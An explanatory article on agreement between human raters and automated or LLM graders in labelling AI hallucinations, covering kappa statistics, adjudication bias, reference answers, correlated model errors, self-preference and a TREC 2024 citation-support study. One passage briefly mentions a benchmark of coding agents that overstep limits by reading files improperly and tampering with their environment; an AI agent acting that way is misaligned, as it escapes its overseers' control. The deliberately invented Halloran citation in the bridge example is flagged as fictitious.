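# Human Raters and Automated Graders for Detecting Hallucinations: Agreement and Blind Spots

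## What counts as a hallucination and how agreement between judges is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not its content is true. A hallucination is a statement by such a system that is false, invented, or unsupported by the source it should have relied on. To measure how often a model hallucinates, human raters or automated graders (programs) label its outputs as hallucinated or not. Automated graders do a growing share of this work. Both make mistakes, so researchers usually compare their labels and report how often they agree.

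Agreement is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a user gives a model a short newspaper article about the Forth Bridge in Scotland and asks how the bridge came about. The model answers:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1889. Its engineers chose a massive cantilever design because the Tay Bridge had collapsed in 1879. See R. Halloran, "Steel and Caution", *Journal of Scottish Bridge History*, 1994.

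The bridge opened in March 1890. If the newspaper article also says 1889, a rater who checks the answer against it will pass the date, while one who looks up the bridge will flag it. The article mentions the collapse and the cantilever design without connecting them, so a strict reader flags the "because" in the claim about the engineers' motive. A railway historian accepts it, since the collapse did end an earlier plan for a suspension bridge over the Forth. The author, article and journal in the reference do not exist. A hurried rater may accept the reference because it looks like a citation. A careful one searches, finds nothing, and still has to decide whether the cited article is invented or just old and obscure.

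### Faithfulness and factuality

A statement is faithful if the supplied document supports it, even if the document is wrong. It is factual if it is true, as far as the available evidence shows. The opening date is faithful but false, the engineers' motive is true but not supported by the document, and the reference is neither faithful nor factual.

The distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give the example of an article about a London mayoral election. One model's summary added the year, 2016, which is correct but not in the article, and also invented a member of parliament. For their main study, they took 500 BBC articles, each with four summaries by models and one by a journalist, which was the article's opening sentence. Three trained annotators marked any words that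 the rest of the article did not support. Annotators then checked the marked model summaries for truth, using Wikipedia and Google. More than 90% of what the models had added from outside the article was wrong, so an unfaithful summary was usually false too. But the annotators also found unsupported words in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, because BBC opening sentences often carry facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. A judge who looked only at faithfulness would have failed these summaries, although Maynez and colleagues presumed them true and did not check them.

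The standard for what counts as a hallucination depends on the task, and researchers do not always say which one they are using. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose deciding beforehand what counts as the truth for the task, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

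Under that definition, an unknown claim is not automatically a hallucination. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses a wider definition that includes statements that look factual but that no known evidence can verify. Two judges who ran the same search for the Halloran reference and found nothing could therefore label it differently.

Unsupported inferences are probably the most common source of honest disagreement. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article states that he collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. That is true, but the inference requires knowing that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues created a separate label for sentences that the document supports only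 when combined with outside knowledge. Two graduate students applied their scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 9% of the sentences received this label, and about 15% were plainly unfaithful. Unless the instructions specify how much outside knowledge raters may use, even careful raters will disagree on such sentences.

### The judges

The term "human rater" covers people with very different preparation, so it matters a good deal who labelled a test set. Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, usually after reading short instructions. Trained annotators practise on the specific task first; those of Maynez and colleagues went through two pilot studies. Domain experts, such as physicians or lawyers, have knowledge that instructions cannot supply. Ding and colleagues list eleven test sets for faithfulness, including their own. Crowd workers alone labelled four of them, graduate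 students labelled two, and ChatGPT labelled one.

The oldest automated graders for this task are word-overlap metrics. The best known, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. It takes little compute but barely registers the errors at issue, since "opened in 1889" and "opened in 1890" differ by a single token. An entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, comes much closer to measuring faithfulness. When Maynez and colleagues compared both with their annotators' faithfulness labels, the correlation was 0.197 for the simplest version of ROUGE and 0.431 for the entailment classifier, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The classifier's correlation with the labels for truth was only 0.264, which is unsurprising because it had only the article to check against.

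An LLM judge is a large language model with a prompt that asks for a verdict. It needs no special training and can follow a written definition, but LLM judges differ in how readily they flag errors. This affects their precision, the share of flagged items that are real errors, and their recall, the share of real errors that they flag. In tests by Ding and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 21.3%, so about nine in ten of its flags were correct, but it missed almost four in five errors. GPT-5 had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 71.0%. Both are 2025 models, and the figures exclude grey-zone sentences, so they describe the clearer cases.

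A judge that sees only the supplied document cannot catch an error copied from it. The judge needs another source, and some automated graders now search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety report published with that model in August 2025, describes a grader that works in two steps. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the factual claims in an answer. Separate runs of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, look for evidence online, and mark each claim true, false or unsure. Such a grader might catch the bridge's opening date and the Halloran reference, but it can also fail in new ways, by leaving a claim off the list or relying on an inaccurate web page.

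### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two judges is to count how often they give the same label. The trouble is that two judges who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of items on which the judges agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged items at random at its own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

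Take 1,000 answers. Two raters flag 50 each, and 25 of those flags fall on the same answers.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Rater A passes | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 25 + 925 = 950 of the 1,000 answers, so $P_o$ is 0.95. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the answers and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so $P_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

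If each rater instead flags 500 answers, with 475 in common, they still agree on 950. But chance agreement is now only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. A common rule of thumb is that kappa should be at least 0.60, so the same 95% agreement easily meets the threshold here but not in the previous case.

The drop in kappa reflects a real difference that matters for catching hallucinations. Rater B confirmed only half of rater A's flags where errors were rare, but 95% of them where half the answers were flagged. Yet kappa also changes with prevalence when the raters' skill stays fixed. Two raters who each catch 90% of real errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, with independent mistakes, would have a kappa of 0.72 if half the answers contained an error, but 0.41 if one in twenty did. Their precision would also fall, from 95% to 49%, because even a low rate of false alarms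 adds up when most answers are sound. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) plots how kappa depends on prevalence for raters of equal and constant accuracy, and finds the effect noticeable once prevalence passes about 60%.

Kappa becomes uninformative when nearly every item gets the same label. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compares the model Gemini-3-Flash with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the agent's environment, a violation that hardly ever occurred. Chance agreement on tampering was close to 1, so a few disputed cases pushed kappa below zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, both annotators gave the top mark to every item on one scale. Chance agreement was therefore exactly 1, which left kappa undefined because its formula became zero divided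 by zero.

Some researchers therefore report other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which uses deliberately skewed validation sets, reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, so for two labels it equals $2P_o - 1$. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks when one label dominates. For the two raters who shared 25 of their 50 flags, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is about 0.94. Both values seem to me too reassuring for rare errors, because the raters agreed on only half of what they flagged.

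The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a better approach for medical tests. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), it discourages reporting any overall agreement figure alone, including kappa, and asks for the full two-by-two table and separate agreement figures for positives and negatives. For the same two raters, those figures are 50% and 97%, so agreement is much weaker on positives. Both figures also depend on how common errors are, so they may not apply to a different set of answers. Test sets are often unrepresentative. For GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI measured hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warned that the error rates there should be much higher than in ordinary use.

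Raw agreement and kappa can differ even when labels are not skewed, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and links the gap to the dominance of one category. But those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, which is what two evenly used labels would produce. A low kappa can also result from real differences between judges. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLM judges with identical prompts applied treatment labels at clearly different rates, and their average kappa was 0.118.

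This literature also uses three other measures. Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) notes that the problem with dominant labels affects all kappa-like measures. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and can be used with missing ratings and ordered scales. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two judges rank the same items, which are often whole AI systems.

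### Agreement is not accuracy

None of these statistics measures whether the judges are right. Two raters who both check the bridge answer against the newspaper article will agree that 1889 is fine, and their kappa will go up even if the date is wrong. Agreement statistics can't reveal a shared blind spot, which is an error that both judges miss.

Known-answer items are one way around this problem. The researcher fixes the labels of some items in advance and hides them among the others. If a rater flags 80 of 100 planted false dates, the rater's recall on false dates is 80%, and calculating it doesn't require a second rater. Researchers can measure false alarms in the same way by planting answers known to be sound. Liu and colleagues propose doing this at scale with artificial worlds, such as games and simulated databases, where the rules determine whether a claim is true. The method's weakness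 is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. An experimenter's false date may be easier to spot than a model's plausible but false causal explanation. The FDA gives the same warning about medical studies, where leaving out the difficult patients makes a test look better than it will be in use.

The other way is adjudication, in which another reviewer settles the items on which the first judges disagreed. It is popular because it saves work. In the example of 1,000 answers, the reviewer checks only the 50 disputed ones. The other 950 keep the label both raters gave them, even if it is wrong.

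A hypothetical example in the FDA guidance shows how large this distortion can be. A new test and an existing comparison test are each used on 220 patients, and a reference method determines who is actually ill.

| New test | Comparison test | Patients | Really ill | Really well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
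| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. Both are wrong about seven of them, including six ill people whom both tests miss. If the tests erred independently, we would expect only one or two such patients. Whatever makes an illness hard for one test to detect tends to make it hard for the other.

Suppose the researcher now checks the nine disputed patients with the reference method and finds that the new test was right about eight of them. Once the comparison test's results for those eight are corrected, the two tests agree on 219 of 220 patients, or 99.5%. The new test now seems to have found 45 of 46 ill people, a recall of 98%, but it actually found 44 of 51, or 86%. The researcher never rechecked the six ill people both tests missed, so they still count as healthy. This procedure can only raise apparent agreement, because it can move disputed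 cases into the agreed group but never moves agreed cases out. As the FDA points out, even settling the disputes by coin flip would raise agreement; here it would reach about 98% on average. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against retesting only the disputed cases.

The same pattern appears in checks of AI graders. OpenAI validated the web-searching grader it used on real ChatGPT conversations by having people independently assess claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the people did, which it took as grounds for confidence in the grader. This is decent evidence that the grader did better than those raters on disputed claims, but it doesn't show how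 many false claims both had accepted when they agreed. And because people saw only the extracted claims, the comparison could not detect errors that the grader had failed to extract.

A milder version of this problem affects the figures from Ding and colleagues. A second annotator reviewed every label, which is more than many studies do. But the annotators then rechecked any label that at least one of five LLM judges disagreed with, and one of those judges was GPT-5, which was later evaluated against the same labels. GPT-5's advantage may be small because people made the final decisions, but DeepSeek-V3's disagreements did not prompt a comparable review.

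Reviewing some of the items on which the judges agree can solve this problem. The FDA suggests applying the reference method to every disputed case and to a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to estimate the true error rates. In the same way, a small sample of human-checked items can correct an automated grader's count. But the sample of agreed items has to be large enough to catch the errors both judges make. In the FDA's example, six of the 171 patients who tested negative on both tests were ill, and a random sample of 20 of those 171 would miss all six nearly half the time.

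## Question answering with and without a reference answer

Automated graders come closest to human judgement on short factual questions that have a known correct answer (the reference answer). A grader given the reference answer only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing, which it can do without recalling facts such as when a novel was published or how many episodes a series had.

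### Grading against a reference

Word overlap with a reference answer is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. A common variant of ROUGE doubles the number of words that two texts share in the same order and divides by their combined length. Researchers often treat any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference is just "1813". The texts share one word and have thirteen in total, so this correct answer scores 2/13, or about 0.15, and is counted as a hallucination. Another model says a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has "23 episodes" where the reference says "24 episodes". That wrong answer scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes.

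The researchers compared ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human raters. They used 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions from real Google searches, and deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Three annotators labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations. The annotators were unpaid volunteers, recruited from the researchers' friends and acquaintances, who followed written guidelines. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.799.

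The paper contains two incompatible descriptions of how ROUGE did. According to the abstract, it had high recall and very low precision. According to the main text, it had high precision but missed many hallucinations. The published figures support the abstract, provided that "hallucinated" is the positive class, meaning the label that the grader is trying to detect. They fit a sample of 70 hallucinated and 130 sound answers:

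| | Hallucinations caught (of 70) | False alarms (of 130) | Precision | Recall | Kappa with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The paper gives only the ratios, but these counts reproduce all of them. If "correct" were the positive class instead, ROUGE would have passed 167 of the 200 answers. That is hard to believe, because in one of the paper's larger tests, ROUGE passed 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the same kind of question and the judge passed 39.0%.

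ROUGE and the judge caught the same number of hallucinations, but ROUGE did so by flagging almost every answer. The judge also wrongly flagged nearly one in five sound answers. Both would probably do better on ordinary answers, since this sample contained many disputed ones.

Faulty labels also distort the evaluation of hallucination detectors, which try to spot hallucinations without a reference, for instance by measuring the model's uncertainty. The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, this detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's.

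The abstract reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%, which still leaves a detector that had seemed useful barely better than guessing. The judge's mistakes can't explain much of the drop. If they occurred at the rates found in the human study and were unrelated to perplexity, correcting for them would raise the score only to about 0.62.

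Answer length is a better explanation. ROUGE fails long answers almost automatically, so any detector that tracks length scores well when ROUGE supplies the labels. The length of Mistral's answers alone gave an average AUROC of 0.908 over three sets of questions, higher than any of the real detectors. With the judge's labels, that fell to 0.644. But the score for semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, changed comparatively little, and a few detectors scored higher for Llama 3.1 8B under the judge's labels.

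The human study covered only one model and one set of questions, while the re-evaluation used the judge on two models and three sets. The re-evaluation's results depend on the judge being about as accurate on the combinations of model and question set that the human study did not cover.

### What 150 or 200 labels can show

Many papers that use an LLM judge include a human check of about this size. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict whether a model that answers questions about images is about to hallucinate. GPT-4 labelled the hallucinations by comparing the model's answers with reference answers. Three expert annotators then labelled 200 examples, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of the examples.

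That leaves six disagreements, and the 97% agreement doesn't show whether GPT-4 missed hallucinations or raised false alarms. By GPT-4's labels, roughly one answer in ten contained a hallucination. If the sample had the same mix, it held about 20, and a judge that never flagged anything would have matched the experts on 90% of the examples. GPT-4 might have missed six of the 20, for a recall of 70%, or caught all 20 and raised six false alarms. Kogilathota and colleagues stratified their sample, so it may have contained more than 20 hallucinations.

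A judge that catches all of 20 hallucinations could still have a true recall as low as 83%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Estimating a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 hallucinations, which means labelling about 1,400 answers if one in ten contains an error. The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* was more informative than its size suggests because 70 of its 200 answers were hallucinated, but the 95% interval for the judge's recall still runs from about 88% to 99%.

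Measured agreement also depends on the choice of human rater. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded users' questions without changing their meaning to see whether models would stop relying on the documents they were given. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged whether each answer was faithful to its document, and two annotators checked 150 random examples using the same instructions. The judge's kappa for hallucinations was 0.799 with one annotator and 0.860 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.792.

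On those figures, the judge agreed with each annotator about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. But its precision was 75.0% and its recall 100% by the first annotator's labels, compared with 86.8% and 93.9% by the second's. Without adjudication, readers can't tell which pair of figures is more accurate. The check also can't reveal blind spots that the annotators and the judge share.

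A small check is enough to identify a bad grader, and two hundred labels easily showed that ROUGE was worse than the LLM judge. A check of that size is far less useful for determining whether a good judge misses 2% or 12% of hallucinations, or whether it does worse on one model's answers than on another's.

### Taking the reference away

Reference answers are expensive, so many evaluations ask an LLM judge to assess an answer without one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested how LLM judges perform on questions they could not answer correctly themselves.

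The researchers recruited financial professionals to write 160 business and finance questions, each with a full worked answer. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Writing and checking each question and answer took about an hour. The researchers also added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of these answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, and rewrote them.

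Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also labelled the answers to them. They had the reference answer, could use other sources but not chatbots, and failed an answer if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped 14% of the answers because the annotators reached no consensus or were unsure, so agreement on the rest is probably higher than it would be on unfiltered model answers.

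Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The researchers also recorded whether each judge had answered each question correctly itself. The table gives kappa between the judges' grades and the human labels when the judges graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference | Judge answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference |
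|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge's agreement with the experts was close to chance on questions the judge had answered wrongly. On the questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, an expert reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the experts more when given their reference than GPT-4o did without one. Within each half of the table, a judge graded the same answers and only the reference changed. The two halves aren't strictly comparable with each other because they cover different questions with different shares of correct answers, which affects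 kappa.

In a second test, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. This was easier, but the pattern was the same. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

Some of the benefit of expert references may come from the study's design. The people who labelled the answers used the same references as the judges, so an error in a reference could lead both to make the same mistake. This probably explains little of the jump from 0.16 to 0.81, because the professionals had checked their references. But the study measures only how well judges apply a trusted answer.

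A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the expert references so that they looked similar but led to a wrong result. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the expert's, and 0.21 with the altered one. Judges given an altered reference marked many correct answers wrong, although they occasionally detected the error and disregarded it. The 15 faulty references in MT-Bench show that such errors can easily happen by accident.

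The expert doesn't have to write the reference, however. On the same questions, references written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people gave a kappa of 0.61, not clearly different from 0.69 given the margins of error. Checking a reference once is much less work than checking every answer to the question. Researchers who grade summaries have tried something similar, showing the judge examples that people have already labelled.

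All five judges date from 2024, and current models would answer more of these questions correctly. But the newest models need harder test questions, and the judge is often no more accurate than the model it grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that correcting such a judge's verdicts with a human-labelled sample can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

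A judge that doesn't know an answer could still be useful if its mistakes differed from those of the model it grades, because it would tend to reject wrong answers that didn't match its own. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' mistakes differ, using answers to multiple-choice questions collected by two public leaderboards.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from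 different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline for this overlap because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people. Part of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. Whatever the cause, a model used as a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. A weaker model gets 70 questions right, all of which the judge also gets right. Of the 20 questions that both miss, they give the same wrong answer to 12. The judge accepts the 70 correct answers and those 12 wrong ones, so the weaker model appears to score 82.

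Suppose a stronger model gets 90 questions right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. The judge rejects the model's other ten correct answers because they differ from its own. If the judge and the model give the same wrong answer to six of the remaining ten questions, the judge accepts those six, and the model appears to score 86. The real gap of 20 points then appears to be only four.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the best model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. This simplifies judging, because a model prompted to assess an answer can reason about it and may revise its own answer. But it closely resembles the tests in which Krumdick and colleagues gave judges their own answers as references.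 In those tests too, agreement with people fell sharply on questions the judge had got wrong.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Fifteen models that were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would reach 95% by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested such a vote on questions about the Colombian legal system. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%. These models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a panel of judges without references would have the same problem. When two models agree with each other but not with human raters, as happened on cited answers in the TREC 2024 retrieval track, their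 agreement doesn't by itself show who is right.

### Self-preference

A grader may also overrate text that it or a related model generated. Researchers call this self-preference. Unlike a shared mistake, it could affect even answers that the grader has the knowledge to assess.

Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) reported self-preference in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, a study of messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They collected 157 patient enquiries, the care team's reply to each, and a second reply from a GPT-4-based bot with access to the patient's records. Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without knowing who had written them. A fourth reviewed 41 replies on which the scores differed widely, and a fifth resolved two more.

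The clinicians rated the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher for empathy. Four LLM judges (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) then graded the replies under the same instructions. According to Hao and colleagues, all four rated the bot higher on every criterion, and GPT-4's scores suggested a bias towards text from its own architecture.

The scores could equally reflect a general bias towards the style of AI-written text. Out of 20 points, GPT-4o gave the bot an average of 17.70 and the care team 15.83, a gap of 1.87. The gap was 1.91 for Gemini and 1.93 for Llama, although neither model is related to the bot. If self-preference were the main cause, the OpenAI graders should have had a larger gap than the others. GPT-4's own scores would be the most direct evidence, but the paper reports them inconsistently. In the main text, GPT-4 scores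 the bot higher, while a figure caption gives the bot 17.7 and the care team 19.45.

Sharma and colleagues found little sign that their judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, favoured its own model family. Gemini was also one of the models they tested, so they compared the judge's agreement with the annotators on Gemini's answers and on GPT-5-nano's. Kappa was 0.834 and 0.885 for Gemini's answers, depending on the annotator, and 0.809 and 0.813 for GPT-5-nano's.

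This check can rule out a very large bias toward the judge's own answers, but it is weak evidence against a smaller one. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 8 to 21 hallucinations in each comparison. Kappa also combines missed hallucinations with false alarms, whereas a self-preferring judge would mainly miss errors in its own answers. The judge's recall against the second annotator's labels was 90.5% on Gemini's answers and 100% on GPT-5-nano's. Self-preference would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference could come from only two missed hallucinations.

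The two studies may also differ for a simpler reason. The clinical graders gave overall scores for qualities such as clarity and empathy, where style can easily influence a verdict. Sharma's judge checked each answer against a supplied document for specific kinds of unsupported claim, and having that document leaves less room for preference to affect the verdict.

Krumdick and colleagues' comparison of references supports this. On average, judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or used one they had written themselves, and an expert reference narrowed it. But part of the gap would appear even if judges had no preference for their own writing. A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions it couldn't answer, where it grades badly no matter who wrote the answer, while other models' wrong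 answers include some to questions the judge could answer.

Using a judge from a different company than the model being graded should reduce the judge's preference for its own text, but the judge may still make many of the same factual mistakes and prefer AI-written prose in general. A verified reference answer addresses the factual mistakes more directly.

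## Citation support in the TREC 2024 retrieval track

A judge checking a citation only has to decide whether the cited passage supports the sentence, and doesn't need to know the answer to the user's question. Even so, trained raters and GPT-4o gave the same label only 56% of the time in a large 2025 comparison.

The comparison used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) since 1991. Research teams run their systems on a shared set of questions, and NIST assessors judge the results. In 2024 TREC added a track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves passages and then writes an answer that cites them. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could take over checking those citations.

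### How the study worked

The organisers took questions from Bing's search logs and favoured broad ones that need a long answer, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". Systems drew on about 113 million web passages and listed the passages cited in each sentence of an answer. Thakur and colleagues analysed answers from 45 systems on 36 questions, which TREC calls topics.

The judges saw one sentence and one cited passage at a time and chose among three labels. "Full support" means the passage backs everything in the sentence, "partial support" means it backs some of the sentence, and "no support" means it backs none. NIST trained its raters for the task. GPT-4o returned a label without an explanation.

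These labels measure faithfulness to the cited passage, so a true sentence with the wrong citation gets "no support". Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the budget allowed the judges to check only the first. Some sentences labeled "no support" may therefore have been supported by another citation.

Raters labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch for 22 of the topics, and 4,165 pairs with GPT-4o's labels visible for the other 14.

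### Agreement on individual sentences

The table shows how the labels compared when raters worked from scratch, as percentages of all pairs.

| NIST rater | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Partial support | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Full support | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

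Exact agreement, the sum of the diagonal, was 56.0%. Chance agreement, calculated from the row and column totals, is 0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461, or about 0.34, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. When raters could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement was 72.1% and kappa was about 0.57.

Thakur and colleagues describe the agreement as good. The kappa of 0.33 is well short of the usual threshold of 0.60, but kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious, and most of these were minor. About 83% of the disagreements were between "partial support" and a neighbouring label, and the judges chose opposite ends of the scale on only 7.4% of pairs. A version of kappa that gives half credit for a one-step difference comes to about 0.43. "Partial support" is also a very broad label, covering both a sentence with one wrong date and a sentence with only one correct name.

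GPT-4o gave a higher support label than the NIST raters on 30.8% of pairs and a lower one on 13.2%. For anyone who wants to find unsupported sentences, this imbalance matters more than the overall agreement. If the NIST labels were all correct, GPT-4o's "no support" label would have a precision of 76% but a recall of only 39%, meaning it missed most of the sentences for which raters saw no support.

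It isn't clear how much better another person would have done. Each pair received one NIST label, so the study did not measure agreement between two NIST raters.

### Why system rankings still matched

TREC mainly exists to compare systems, and for that purpose GPT-4o did much better. Thakur and colleagues scored each system by counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the average score over sentences that have a citation, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences, with uncited ones counting as 0. An answer with one fully supported, one partly supported and one uncited sentence has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.50.

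They then compared the two judges' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label in view |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, precision | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Individual answers, recall | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Whole systems, precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Whole systems, recall | 0.89 | 0.82 |

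Averaging explains much of the difference in agreement between individual answers and whole systems. In the from-scratch condition, each system's score rests on about 150 judgements, so many errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's leniency doesn't cancel out, and over all pairs its average score was 0.64, compared with 0.53 from the raters. But if every system had gained the same 0.11, their order would not have changed.

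The systems also varied widely in quality. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a longer version by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), lists every system's scores. Weighted precision based on the raters' labels ranged from 0.13 to 0.79, excluding one system whose figures look like a data error. Almost any sensible judge would rank a system that scores 0.7 above one that scores 0.2, and each such easy pair raises tau.

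GPT-4o and the raters agreed less on how to order the top-scoring systems. For the 20 systems that the raters scored highest, the published precision figures give a tau of about 0.74 when raters judged from scratch, with 25 of 190 pairs in opposite order. When raters could see GPT-4o's label, tau for the top 20 was only about 0.4. GPT-4o's leniency raised systems' scores by anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19, which is enough to reorder systems with close scores.

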